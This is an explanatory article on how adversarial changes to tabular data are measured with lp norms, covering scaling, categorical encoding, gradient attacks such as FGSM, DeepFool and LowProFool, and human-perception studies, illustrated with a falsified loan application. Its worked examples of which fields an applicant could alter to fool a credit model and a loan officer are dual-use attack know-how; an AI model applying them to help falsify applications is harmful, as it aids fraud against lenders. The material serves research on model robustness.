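# Measuring how noticeable an adversarial change is in non-image data with lp norms and Euclidean distance

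## How the distance between two records is calculated

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers first described such inputs for image classifiers, where a change to the pixels too faint to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Models that use tabular data have the same weakness. A credit model, for instance, takes one row per applicant, with columns ("features") such as age and income, and predicts whether each applicant is likely to repay. An applicant who alters a few entries may change the prediction. In a real bank, the altered application must also get past staff and routine checks, so researchers who study these attacks want to know how noticeable each change is.

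Researchers usually measure how noticeable an adversarial change is by the distance between the original record and the altered one. If the original record is a list of numbers x and the altered record is x′, the perturbation is their difference, δ = x′ − x. It has one number per feature, which is zero if the attacker left that feature unchanged. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, define an adversarial example as a record x + δ that stays similar to x but that the model labels incorrectly. Similarity is harder to define than an incorrect label is to check, so researchers use a norm, a rule that turns δ into a single number, its size. They then take a small size as evidence that nobody would notice the change.

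### Why a number stands in for the eye

For images, there is some support for using a norm in place of human judgment. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, relied on earlier work suggesting that the common norms roughly track how different two images look to people. They added that no metric matches human perception perfectly, and they limited the claim to images: "In each domain, the distance metric that we must use is different." A researcher who doubts the number can also compare the two images by eye.

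A reader can't check a row of a table this way. To judge whether an entry looks odd, they have to know what the column means, which values occur in practice and which combinations make sense. He and colleagues illustrate the difference by running one attack on two kinds of input. The altered photograph of a sleeping koala looks the same as the original, but a reader can easily spot the changed values in the altered medical record, which comes from a diabetes dataset.

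Experts who could supply that knowledge are seldom available, because most studies use public datasets that come without them. The 2024 study left out one published attack because the attack needs a list of domain rules, which the public datasets did not include. A norm needs only the two rows and, for scaling, some summary of each column, such as its smallest and largest value. This convenience explains much of its popularity, but it also means that the calculation takes no account of what a person would notice. A loan officer can rarely even compare the altered record with the original, as the norm does, because the officer normally has only the submitted application.

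### Four norms and one loan application

Most of the norms in this literature come from a single formula, the lp norm, in which p is a number that the researcher chooses:

lp = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Four versions matter for tables:

- l0 = the number of features for which δᵢ is not zero
- l1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- l2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- linf = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

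The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line or Euclidean distance, and l1 is the distance along a grid of streets. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum more and more, and linf is the limit of that process. The l0 count is not strictly a norm: doubling every change ought to double the size, and it leaves the count where it was. He and colleagues group l1, l2 and linf under the name "proximity" and call l0 "sparsity", with lower values better for the attacker in both cases. (Their printed formula for proximity lacks the absolute-value signs. Taken literally it would let a rise in income cancel an equal fall in age, and l1 would come out as zero.)

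A loan application with four features can illustrate how the four measures behave. Min-max scaling, the usual preparation in studies of tabular attacks, first rescales each feature so that its smallest value in the data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Change A adds 20,000 to the applicant's income and leaves the other features alone. Change B raises every scaled feature by 0.05.

| Feature | Range in the data | Original | After change A | After change B |
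|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 98 | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Income | 0 to 200,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| Existing loans | 0 to 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Months at address | 0 to 400 | 100 | 100 | 120 |

In scaled units, change A is (0, 0.1, 0, 0) and change B is (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). Their sizes are:

| | l0 | l1 | l2 | linf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change B | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

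Change A is smaller under l0 and l1, and change B is smaller under linf. They tie under l2 because squaring shrinks small numbers. The four changes of 0.05 in B contribute 0.0025 each, which adds up to the 0.01 contributed by the single change to income in A. Carlini and Wagner make the same observation about images, where l2 can stay low even when the attacker has changed many pixels. A faint change to thousands of pixels can plausibly go unnoticed in a photograph, but spreading a change across a form with four fields makes every field wrong.

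Each norm assumes a different way of checking a record. Counting the changed features suits someone who compares each entry with payslips and a rental contract, since every altered entry is another chance to discover the change. Taking the largest change suits someone who skims for a single value that looks out of place. The l2 norm, which uses a sum of squares, is harder to match to how a person reads, and the main arguments for it are its convenient mathematics and its past use with images.

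Change B also produces a record with 2.5 existing loans, which a clerk would notice but none of the four numbers in the table reflects. If the attacker corrects this to a whole number, which change is smaller depends on the rounding. Rounding up to three loans raises the l2 size of B to 0.13, which makes A the smaller change, while rounding down to two lowers it to 0.087, which makes B smaller.

### What the scaling decides

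The tie at 0.1 depended on the scaling. In the form's original units, change A has an l2 size of 20,000, while change B has a size of √(4² + 10,000² + 0.5² + 20²), or about 10,000.02, which is half as large. Income accounts for almost all of B's size; the four years of age, the half loan and the twenty months together add only about 0.02. If the incomes are written in thousands, however, A measures 20 and B measures 22.7, so the order flips although neither application has changed further. Only l0 stays the same under such conversions, because whether a feature has changed doesn't depend on its unit.

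Min-max scaling removes the units but makes every distance depend on the most extreme records in the data. If an applicant with an income of 2,000,000 joins the dataset, the income range becomes ten times as wide. Change A still adds 20,000 to the same person's income, but its size falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Change B, whose entries also stay the same, falls only to 0.087 because three of its four parts don't involve income. More seriously, a rule that no feature may move by more than 0.05 now lets an attacker change income by 100,000 instead of 10,000.

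*Unbiased mixed variables distance* (van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues, 2024) describes range scaling as very sensitive to outliers and reports simulations showing how much the shape of a feature's distribution matters even without them. With 500 records, the average gap between two randomly chosen records was 0.33 of the range for an evenly spread feature, 0.19 for a bell-shaped one and 0.09 for a strongly skewed one. The skewed feature had many low values and a long tail of high ones, as incomes often do. A scaled change of 0.1 is therefore less than a third of the average gap on the evenly spread feature, but slightly more than the average gap on the skewed one. The gap also depends on the number of records, because a larger sample tends to reach further into the tail. With only 50 records, the average gap on the skewed feature was 0.17.

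Other scalings reduce the effect but don't remove it. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, gave average gaps of 1.15 for the evenly spread feature and 0.77 for the skewed one. Dividing by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, gave 0.67 and 1.49, so the skewed feature counted for more. van de Velden and colleagues propose dividing each feature's contribution by its own average gap, which makes all features contribute equally on average. Their method is meant for clustering and displaying data, where equal contributions are a sensible starting point. No column statistic can establish whether people notice a change to one column as readily as a change to another.

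Each of these scalings gives every feature a weight, which the researcher has adopted by default. With a weighted norm, the researcher chooses the weights explicitly and multiplies each feature's change by its weight. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how features vary together.

### Categories have no natural distance

Many columns hold words. Suppose the loan form also asks for employment status, with four options: employee, self-employed, unemployed and retired. Norms work only on numbers, so the researcher must first convert the words to numbers, and the conversion method determines how large a change from one option to another appears.

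The common method is one-hot encoding, which replaces the feature by one 0/1 column for each category. An employee becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and a self-employed person (0, 1, 0, 0). Switching from one to the other produces the perturbation (−1, +1, 0, 0), with these sizes:

- l0 = 2 in encoded columns, although the attacker changed 1 feature on the form
- l1 = 2
- l2 = √2, or about 1.41
- linf = 1

The switch from "employee" to "self-employed" has an l2 size of 1.41, fourteen times that of change A. It is also larger than the largest possible change to income, from 0 to 200,000, which has a size of exactly 1. A bank might well find the false income more noticeable than the switch in employment status, but the encoding ranks them in the opposite order regardless of the bank's judgment.

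Images raise a similar double-counting problem under l0, because a colour pixel consists of three numbers. Carlini and Wagner count the pixel once if any of the three differs, just as one can count a table's original features instead of its encoded columns. The choice matters because one-hot encoded columns can far outnumber numerical ones. In the version of the Adult income dataset that He and colleagues used, eight categorical features became 98 columns, alongside four numerical features.

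A limit on linf also works poorly with one-hot columns. If no column may move by more than 0.3, an attack can turn (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), which no real applicant could have. Setting the highest column to 1 and the others to 0 makes the record valid again, but it also restores the original employment category. The attack can switch the category only if each of the two columns involved may move by more than 0.5.

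Ordinal encoding assigns a single number to each category, for example 0 for employee, 1 for self-employed, 2 for unemployed and 3 for retired. After min-max scaling, these become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The l0 count is now correct because a switch changes one column. Under the other norms, however, the distance depends on an arbitrary order. A change from employee to self-employed measures 0.33 and a change to retired measures 1, but listing the categories in a different order could change both distances. He et al. rejected ordinal encoding for this reason. The objection is weaker for features with a real order, such as education level, though the equal spacing between levels is still an assumption.

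Another option is to measure numerical and categorical columns separately. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, argue that norms developed for images do not transfer reliably to tables. Their software, AURORA, which tests how well a model withstands attacks, combines a Euclidean distance over scaled numbers with a Hamming distance over categories. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two lists differ, so switching one category counts as 2 because it changes two one-hot columns. AURORA accepts a change at full value if its distance is below a threshold. That threshold is 2 for every categorical feature plus the absolute medians of the numerical features.

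The published test case applied such thresholds to network traffic records with two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state. The thresholds were between 4.02 and 4.07, and the categories account for 4 of that. An attack that changes both categories and leaves the numbers untouched therefore has a distance of exactly 4 and incurs no penalty. One of the tested attacks had a typical distance of 4.0, and its success rate was not reduced. A record with a different protocol and connection state has changed in half of its features, so staying within the threshold is weak evidence that an analyst would not notice. The threshold did catch larger changes. When Silva and colleagues ran the same attack without any rules about valid values, it raised columns that should hold 0 or 1 to as high as 247,739, and the typical distance rose to about 147.

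The coefficient in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties* (Gower, 1971) compares records without encoding them. Gower designed it for biological specimens described by both words and measurements. It gives two records a score from 0 to 1 on each feature. On a categorical feature, they score 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. On a numerical feature, they score 1 − |xᵢ − yᵢ|/R, where R is the range of the feature. The average of the scores is the similarity, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

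For the loan form, now with five features, change A has a Gower distance of 0.1/5 = 0.02, change B has 0.2/5 = 0.04, and a switch of employment status has 1/5 = 0.2. Without categories, Gower's distance is the l1 norm of the min-max scaled record divided by the number of features, so it ranks A and B as l1 does. A category switch now adds as much to the distance as moving a number across its entire range, instead of 1.41 times as much. Gower preferred the range to the standard deviation because it was easier to calculate and because a standard deviation means little in a very mixed population. Because it uses the range, his distance has the same weakness with extreme values as min-max scaling, and the applicant with an income of 2,000,000 distorts it just as badly.

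Gower's distance also gives more weight to categorical features, as van de Velden and colleagues point out. Two random records differ on a feature with five equally common categories 80 per cent of the time, so the average gap is 0.8, against 0.33 or less for the evenly spread, bell-shaped and skewed numerical features in their simulations. Their correction divides each gap by the feature's average gap. A change of category then measures 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a change of 0.1 on the strongly skewed numerical feature measures 0.1/0.09, or about 1.1. If incomes in the loan data were that skewed, an extra 20,000 a year would count for nearly as much as a new employment status. Under one-hot encoding with l2, the change in employment status was fourteen times larger than the change in income.

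### How attacks use the norms

The attack itself also uses a norm, in one of two ways. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tables, defines both as optimisation problems. A bounded attack limits the size of the perturbation to an attack budget, ε (epsilon), and makes the model's error as large as possible within that limit. An unbounded attack sets no limit and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. A later passage in the benchmark paper swaps the two names, but its definitions agree with the 2024 study.

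The norm that an attack keeps small shapes the change it produces. Suppose a simple credit model computes 3 × income − 4 × loans − 0.6 from the scaled features and refuses anyone with a score below zero. The applicant in the example has an income of 0.3 and loans of 0.2, so the score is −0.5 and the model refuses. To reach the boundary at zero, an attacker can take several routes:

| Norm kept as small as possible | Income | Existing loans | l1 | l2 | linf |
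|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linf | +14,286 | −0.71 | 0.143 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
| l2 | +12,000 | −0.80 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| l1 | unchanged | −1.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Keeping linf small spreads the change evenly over the features that the model uses. Keeping l2 small puts more of the change on the features with the most influence on the score, and keeping l1 small puts all of it on the single most influential feature. None of the three gives a whole number of loans. The attacker could instead declare one fewer loan and add 6,667 to income, a change with an l2 size of 0.105, barely above the minimum l2 size.

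Five attacks recur in the studies of tabular data. All of them require access to the model's internals because they use its gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes with each feature.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is bounded and takes a single step. It moves every feature to which the model responds, however weakly, by exactly ε in the direction that increases the error: x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient). The linf size of the change is therefore ε. Carlini and Wagner note that the method's designers aimed for speed, not the smallest possible change.

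The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps instead of a single one and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can follow a curved boundary. After every step, it clips the perturbation to keep it within the budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like BIM but, in the form that He and colleagues describe in the benchmark, starts at a random point within the budget, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Like BIM, it returns to the permitted region after every step. In tabular data, the random start also shifts features that the model doesn't use, and since their gradient is zero, no later step moves them back. In the loan example, this would change age and months at address without helping the attack.

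*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an unbounded method that looks for the smallest l2 change that alters the model's answer. When the boundary is straight, as in the credit model above, the shortest route to it is the perpendicular. If the model computes f(x) = w·x + b, with one weight in w for each feature, the required change is −f(x)·w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the l2 size of the weights. In the example that is 0.5/25 × (3, −4), or (0.06, −0.08), as shown in the l2 row of the table. When the boundary is curved, the method treats it as straight near the current point, takes the perpendicular step, and repeats until the answer changes. A slight overshoot, 2 per cent in the original experiments, carries the record across the boundary.

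DeepFool takes the best available step at each iteration, but the total perturbation isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible. On image classifiers, its perturbations were on average about five times smaller than those of FGSM when measured by the l2 norm, which DeepFool, unlike FGSM, tries to minimise.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, in the l2 version that the tabular studies use, is also unbounded. It minimises the sum of the distance from the original record and a penalty that applies while the model still gives the answer the attacker wants to change. A constant c sets the weight of the penalty. If c is too low, the attack stays close to the original but does not fool the model, and if c is too high, it fools the model with a larger change than necessary. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a binary search for a value of c that balances the two terms. The attack also rewrites the input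 using a rescaled hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) presents this as a way to keep pixel values legal, and it also keeps min-max scaled features in range, though it does not keep a one-hot column at exactly 0 or 1.

Distances from bounded and unbounded attacks need to be compared with care. The distance for an unbounded attack is roughly the change needed to fool the model. FGSM changes every feature it touches by the full ε, whether or not the model required it, so its distance mostly reflects the ε that the experimenter chose. In the 2024 study, He and colleagues gave FGSM and PGD an linf budget of 0.3 and set the unbounded attacks to minimise l2. On the loan form, a budget of 0.3 allows simultaneous changes of 24 years in age, 60,000 in income, three in the number of loans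 and ten years in time at the same address. A budget of 0.071 would have been enough to fool the credit model above. With the full 0.3, FGSM doubles the applicant's income to 120,000 and cuts the existing loans from two to minus one, or to zero if the software clips values to the valid range.

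## Do norms agree with human judgement? The experiments with people

A norm can stand in for imperceptibility only if some threshold separates the changes people notice from those they don't. Every change below the threshold should go unnoticed, which would make a small norm sufficient for imperceptibility. Otherwise, an attacker who stays below the threshold may still be caught. Every change that goes unnoticed should also lie below the threshold, which would make a small norm necessary. If some lie above it, a defender who prepares only for changes below the threshold will miss them.

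Most tests of whether norms agree with human judgement have used images, the only kind of data for which Carlini and Wagner claimed a rough match. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) concluded that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a changed image to look similar to the original.

### A rotated dog and a redrawn digit

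Earlier work on rotated and shifted pictures provided the evidence that a small norm isn't necessary for two pictures to look alike. A slightly rotated photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog, though a classifier may now label it a cat. But nearly every pixel now has the colour of a neighbour, so the norms are very large. For the dog and a similar picture of a horse, both 32 pixels square, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The l2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and linf was at least 0.87 out of 1.

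To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online experiments with 399 participants in the United States. Each participant looked at 25 small pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw pictures altered to fool both the classifier and people. The two kinds of altered pictures were at a similar distance from the originals. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers reasoned that if the groups disagreed about what a picture showed, its versions could not look alike.

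| Norm | Pictures | Size of the change | Participants | Correct labels: unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 75 handwritten digits | 4.9% (classifier) or 4.5% (people too) of pixels, on average | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2 | 100 photographs | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| linf | 100 photographs | 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

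The digits give the clearest result. A member of the team redrew them by hand, changing about 35 of 784 pixels on average, and participants read a different digit almost every time. Their confidence in these answers was 4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5. The attack software changed slightly more pixels, yet people still read 97 per cent of its digits correctly. The pictures that people misread were therefore closer to the originals by the l0 measure.

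The experiments tested whether people recognised a picture, which is easier than noticing an alteration. People can still recognise a seven covered in stray dots, so the 97 per cent doesn't prove that the software's changes were imperceptible. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge this. This limitation doesn't weaken their case against sufficiency, because a picture that people take for a different digit has visibly changed.

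The thresholds are more open to dispute. The researchers chose the l2 distance of 6 themselves because they found no accepted upper limit in the literature. They also concede that a stricter threshold might be enough, although attacks might then fail to fool the classifier.

### One comparison that tests every lp norm

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured the point at which people first notice a change. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration until they could just see it. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

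The design allowed a test of every lp norm at once. If an alteration changes s colour values by the same amount a, its lp size is a × s^(1/p). Two alterations with the same s and a therefore have the same size for every p, wherever they are in the picture. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the photograph of the cat, at random points in one version and around the eyes in the other. If any lp norm matched perception, people would notice both alterations at the same strength. The median strength at which they noticed was 62 for the scattered points and 37 for the eyes. People presumably look at a cat's eyes sooner than at its background, and an lp norm does not depend on where a change is.

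The l3 norm came closest to the participants' judgements, though with wide variation, but attacks usually minimise other norms. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks to see why researchers used norms. Of the 27 that measured changes with pixel norms, half did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and the rest gave no reason.

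### Altered text

Text resembles tabular data more than photographs do. An attack on text typically replaces one word with another, much as an attack on a loan application may replace one employment status with another, and the reader normally sees only the result. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge film and service reviews of at most 50 words that nine published attacks had altered by replacing words. In the main part of the questionnaire, each person read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in mixed order, and never saw two versions of the same text.

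Participants judged 60 per cent of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but they also suspected 21 per cent of the originals. The rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5 to 68.5 per cent, depending on the attack. When participants suspected a text, they could pick out 45 per cent of the replaced words. The changes also made it harder to tell whether a review was meant to be positive or negative. Participants identified the intended sentiment in 72 per cent of altered texts, compared with 89 per cent of originals.

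The usual measure of size for such attacks is the number of replaced words, which corresponds to l0. It partly tracked human judgement. When an attack had replaced more words, people suspected the text more often and found it less clear, but the number had no measurable effect on whether they identified the sentiment or found the replaced words.

Participants suspected 87 per cent of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", and 26 per cent of those they rated "very clear". A reader can judge clarity from the altered text alone, but computing a norm also requires the original.

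### The same budget can be obvious or invisible

The attacks in these three experiments are several years old. More recent image studies have tested newer attacks, and their results vary widely even at the same linf budget.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people clean and altered photographs of birds. Participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, the smallest budget tested. They detected most changes of 4/255 and over 80 per cent of changes of 8/255. Larger budgets were easier to see, so the norm worked as intended in this experiment. The task may have been unusually easy, though, because each participant saw five versions of each of ten photographs, including the clean one.

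Other researchers found that people missed changes at the same budgets. In a user study of altered face photographs, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that people did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8 per cent of the time at 8/255. Participants compared originals with altered versions, so the percentages are not strictly comparable with those for the birds. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduces an attack on models that process both images and text, reports that participants identified only 27.4 per cent of the altered images at 8/255 and 42 per cent at 16/255.

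A second experiment in the 2026 study compared four attacks, all with an linf budget of 16. Ten participants each chose the 20 most altered-looking images out of 40. The researchers had told them that half the images were altered, but all 40 were. Participants chose 84 per cent of the images from one attack, 54 per cent from another and about 30 per cent from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose exactly half the images, the four percentages had to average 50, so they show which attacks were more visible but not how many images a person would flag unprompted. Even so, attacks with the same linf budget differed clearly in how visible they were to people.

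In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts examined physical examples of each attack and voted on which levels of noise were imperceptible. For linf they chose 16/255, four times the budget at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants already detected most of the changes to birds. A threshold set for one kind of picture and one attack evidently does not hold for another, even under the same norm.

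### Does a table escape the objection?

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment in which people, expert or not, tried to spot altered tabular records. One may exist elsewhere, for instance in medical or accounting journals.

Without such an experiment, researchers have made different assumptions about what people would notice. He et al. considered the changes to their medical record easy to see. Ballet et al. (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider tables harder to judge than images because tables are less readable and require expert knowledge. Both may be right, since the altered medical record appeared beside its original, while Ballet et al. had in mind a bank's expert reading a single application.

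Ballet and colleagues knew of Sharif's results but still used a norm, weighted by the importance of each feature. They argued that the objection to norms applies less strongly to tabular data because people cannot manipulate it in the same way as images. They did not say which manipulations they meant, but they had just cited rotated images as an example of the problem. A loan application has no equivalent of a slight rotation, since moving every entry one column to the right would put the applicant's age in the income field, which a clerk would notice.

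Tables do, however, allow other rearrangements that a person would consider harmless. Suppose a form has separate columns for the balances of a first and second loan, each with a range of 0 to 100,000. An applicant who owes 10,000 and 50,000 can list the loans in either order. Swapping them changes the scaled values by 0.4 and −0.4, an l2 size of 0.57. That is more than five times the size of adding 20,000 to the applicant's income in the earlier example, although the debts are the same. A small norm is therefore not necessary for a change to a table to seem harmless either, though such cases may be rarer than in images and depend on how the form is designed.

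The reply also doesn't address the problem of sufficiency. A 20-year-old applicant might have lived at the same address since birth, or 240 months. Adding 20 months has an l2 size of only 0.05, half that of the change in income, but the applicant would then have lived there longer than they have been alive. The age and the time at the address each look ordinary on their own, but a careful reader would notice that they contradict each other.

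Norms also treat all pixels alike, although people pay more attention to some parts of a picture, as in Sen's comparison of the cat's eyes with random points. Ballet and colleagues point out that tabular features are even less interchangeable than pixels, so they introduced weights. Those weights still need testing against the judgement of people who read tabular records.

### How to test a norm on records

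Researchers could run such a test with methods from the image and text studies. They would take several hundred real loan applications, alter some with the attacks under study, and shuffle them together with the rest. No reviewer should see two versions of the same application, since comparing them would make the task easier than it is at a bank.

The reviewers should include loan officers, working with the time and reference data they normally have, such as past applications and typical incomes for each occupation. Comparing them with people who lack this experience would show how much expertise matters. In the text study, readers with professional English detected alterations more accurately than the other two groups, one of which was made up of native speakers. Officers who know that half the applications are altered will probably search harder than they would at work, so at least one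 round should contain only a few altered applications.

For each application, officers would answer "altered", "unaltered" or "cannot tell". *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an image experiment that included a "cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses. The unaltered applications would show how often officers raise false alarms. If officers flag 25 per cent of altered applications and 21 per cent of unaltered ones, the attack is much harder to notice than the first figure alone suggests.

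A small experiment can easily miss a difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so failing to find one does not show that a change is imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for human studies of altered images, sets a tolerance in advance. A change counts as imperceptible if people's average rating of how modified the images look differs from their average rating of the originals by no more than this tolerance. In a study with 346 participants, all six attacks tested failed to produce imperceptible images. These attacks had no norm limit on their changes to pixels, so removing the limit did not make the changes imperceptible. An experiment on loan applications would need roughly 300 independent judgements of altered applications and 300 of unaltered ones to have the conventional 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate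 of 30 per cent from a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. Repeated judgements by the same officer are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher.

The researchers would then calculate l0, l1, l2 and linf for every altered record and plot the detection rate against each norm. If a norm tracks what officers notice, results for different attacks and columns should fall on roughly the same rising curve. If changes of equal size have very different detection rates, officers are using something that the norm doesn't measure.

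The loan form also allows a version of Sen's comparison. Adding 20,000 to income, 40 months to time at the address or eight years to age changes one scaled feature by 0.1. All three changes have an l0 of 1 and a size of 0.1 under every other lp norm. If officers notice the extra income far more often than the extra months, no unweighted lp norm can match their judgement. Further trials could find the sizes at which officers notice the two changes equally often. If 20,000 of income were as noticeable as 120 months at the address, a scaled change in income would need three times the weight of a scaled change in time at the address.

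## Credit applications: weighting each feature by its importance

Ballet and colleagues used a weighted norm to build an attack on credit models, which they called LowProFool, for "low profile". They had no measurements of what officers notice, so they calculated the weights from the credit data.

Ballet and colleagues assume that an officer checks the fields that matter most for the decision, such as income, and skims the rest. An applicant who has to deceive both the model and the officer should therefore leave income nearly unchanged and falsify fields that influence the model but get little attention from the officer. Their example is a form that also asks about pets. Raising the salary would take a smaller change to get approval, but an officer may well notice it. The number of pets would have to change more, though an officer would probably overlook that.

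They measure how perceptible a change is by its weighted norm. In the l2 version that they used in their experiments, this is:

weighted norm = √((v₁δ₁)² + (v₂δ₂)² + … + (vₙδₙ)²)

Here v₁ is the weight of the first feature and δ₁ is the change to that feature. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Ballet and colleagues expected their attack's changes to have larger unweighted norms than the smallest changes that would get an application approved, but they considered the larger changes less perceptible.

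### A correlation in place of an expert

The weights come from Pearson's correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. Ballet and colleagues calculated the correlation of each feature with the label, which in credit data is typically whether the borrower repaid. They ignored the sign, because a feature that strongly predicts default is as important as one that strongly predicts repayment. They then divided each correlation by the sum of the squares of all the correlations. (They describe the result as a vector of length 1, but that would require dividing by the square root of this sum.)

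Suppose a credit model uses only income and months at the address, whose correlations with repayment are 0.3 and 0.1. The squares add up to 0.1, so the weights are 3 and 1. The model computes 4 × income + 3 × months − 2.45 from the min-max scaled features and refuses anyone with a score below zero. The applicant from the earlier example, with an income of 60,000 and 100 months at the address, has scaled values of 0.3 and 0.25 and a score of −0.5. Two ways of reaching zero are:

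| Quantity kept as small as possible | Income | Months at address | Plain l2 | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain l2 | +16,000 | +24 | 0.100 | 0.247 |
| Weighted norm | +4,124 | +56 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The change in the bottom row replaces most of the false income with time at the address. It is 41 per cent larger by the plain norm and 38 per cent smaller by the weighted norm. For a model like this one, which adds up its features, the change with the smallest weighted norm moves each feature in proportion to its influence on the score divided by the square of its weight. Tripling a feature's weight therefore divides its movement, relative to the other features, by nine.

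The advantage holds only if the weights are right. If the officers at this bank ask for a rental contract but rarely for a payslip, the weights should perhaps be 1 for income and 3 for the address. The weighted norm would then be 0.418 for the change in the bottom row and 0.197 for the change in the top row, so an applicant who relied on the correlations would have chosen the more noticeable change.

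Ballet and colleagues chose the correlation with repayment because it is simple and could imitate an expert's intuition, and they note that other definitions of importance would work too. But this correlation describes borrowers, and it matches a loan officer's attention only if officers check each feature roughly in proportion to how well it predicts repayment by itself, which they might not do.

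Pearson's coefficient only detects straight-line relationships. If the youngest and the oldest applicants default more often than those in between, age can matter a great deal and still have a correlation with default near zero. With a correlation of 0.01, its weight in the example would be about 0.1. Adding 40 years to the age of a 38-year-old would then have a weighted norm of 0.05, a sixth of the norm for adding 20,000 to their income, even though anyone who had met the applicant would notice the change in age.

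Past decisions by loan officers can also distort the correlation. A lender that refuses most applicants with low incomes will have few low-income borrowers, so income may predict repayment only weakly among the people it lends to. Income would then get a low weight partly because officers had paid so much attention to it.

The weights don't solve the scaling problem either, because a correlation stays the same whatever units or scaling a researcher chooses for the column.

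LowProFool's weights can come from sources other than a correlation. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library of attacks and defences, includes a version that uses Pearson's coefficient by default but also accepts a list of weights from the user. A bank could enter weights based on tests with its own staff. Researchers working on fraud detection later based a norm on what human operators check. The library can also rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The weights of 3 and 1 then become 0.75 and 0.25, and a weighted norm of 0.247 becomes 0.062. The ranking of the changes stays the same, but readers need to know how the researchers scaled the weights to interpret a published weighted norm.

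### How LowProFool searches

LowProFool looks for a change δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

g(δ) = L(x + δ, t) + λ × weighted norm of δ

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer for the altered record is from the answer t that the attacker wants. The constant λ (lambda) sets the price of a perceptible change. The search takes a fixed number of steps:

1. Start with no change, δ = 0.
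2. Calculate the gradient of g and move δ a small step in the direction that lowers the sum.
3. Add δ to the original record and clip every feature to the range between its smallest and largest values in the data.
4. Return to step 2 until the steps run out, keeping every altered record along the way.
5. Among the records that fool the model, choose the one with the smallest weighted norm.

In their benchmark, He and colleagues describe LowProFool as an updated version of DeepFool, but its search is closer to that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises a similar sum. LowProFool changes the record gradually. The loss pushes the record towards approval, while the weighted norm pulls each feature back towards its original value. The weights are squared in this pull, so in the example it is nine times as strong for a change in income as for an equal scaled change in months.

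If λ is too high, the record may never reach the boundary before the steps run out. If it is too low, the weights hardly matter. Ballet and colleagues chose λ and the step size for each dataset using 50 records they had set aside. They suspected these settings didn't suit all the other records, which would explain some of the attack's failures.

Clipping prevents a negative age or an income higher than any in the data. Ballet and colleagues worried that it might trap the search against a limit, but they report that this didn't happen. Their definition of a coherent record also requires rounding for features that take only whole numbers, but the published algorithm has no rounding step. Rounding can undo an attack. In the example, the smallest weighted change adds 55.7 months at the address. Rounding up to 56 gets the loan approved, but rounding down to 55 leaves the score at −0.005, and the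 loan is refused.

The attacker also needs the model's gradients and the full dataset, which an ordinary loan applicant would not have. Ballet and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a substitute model on the real model's outputs, but they didn't test this.

### Each attack wins on its own measure

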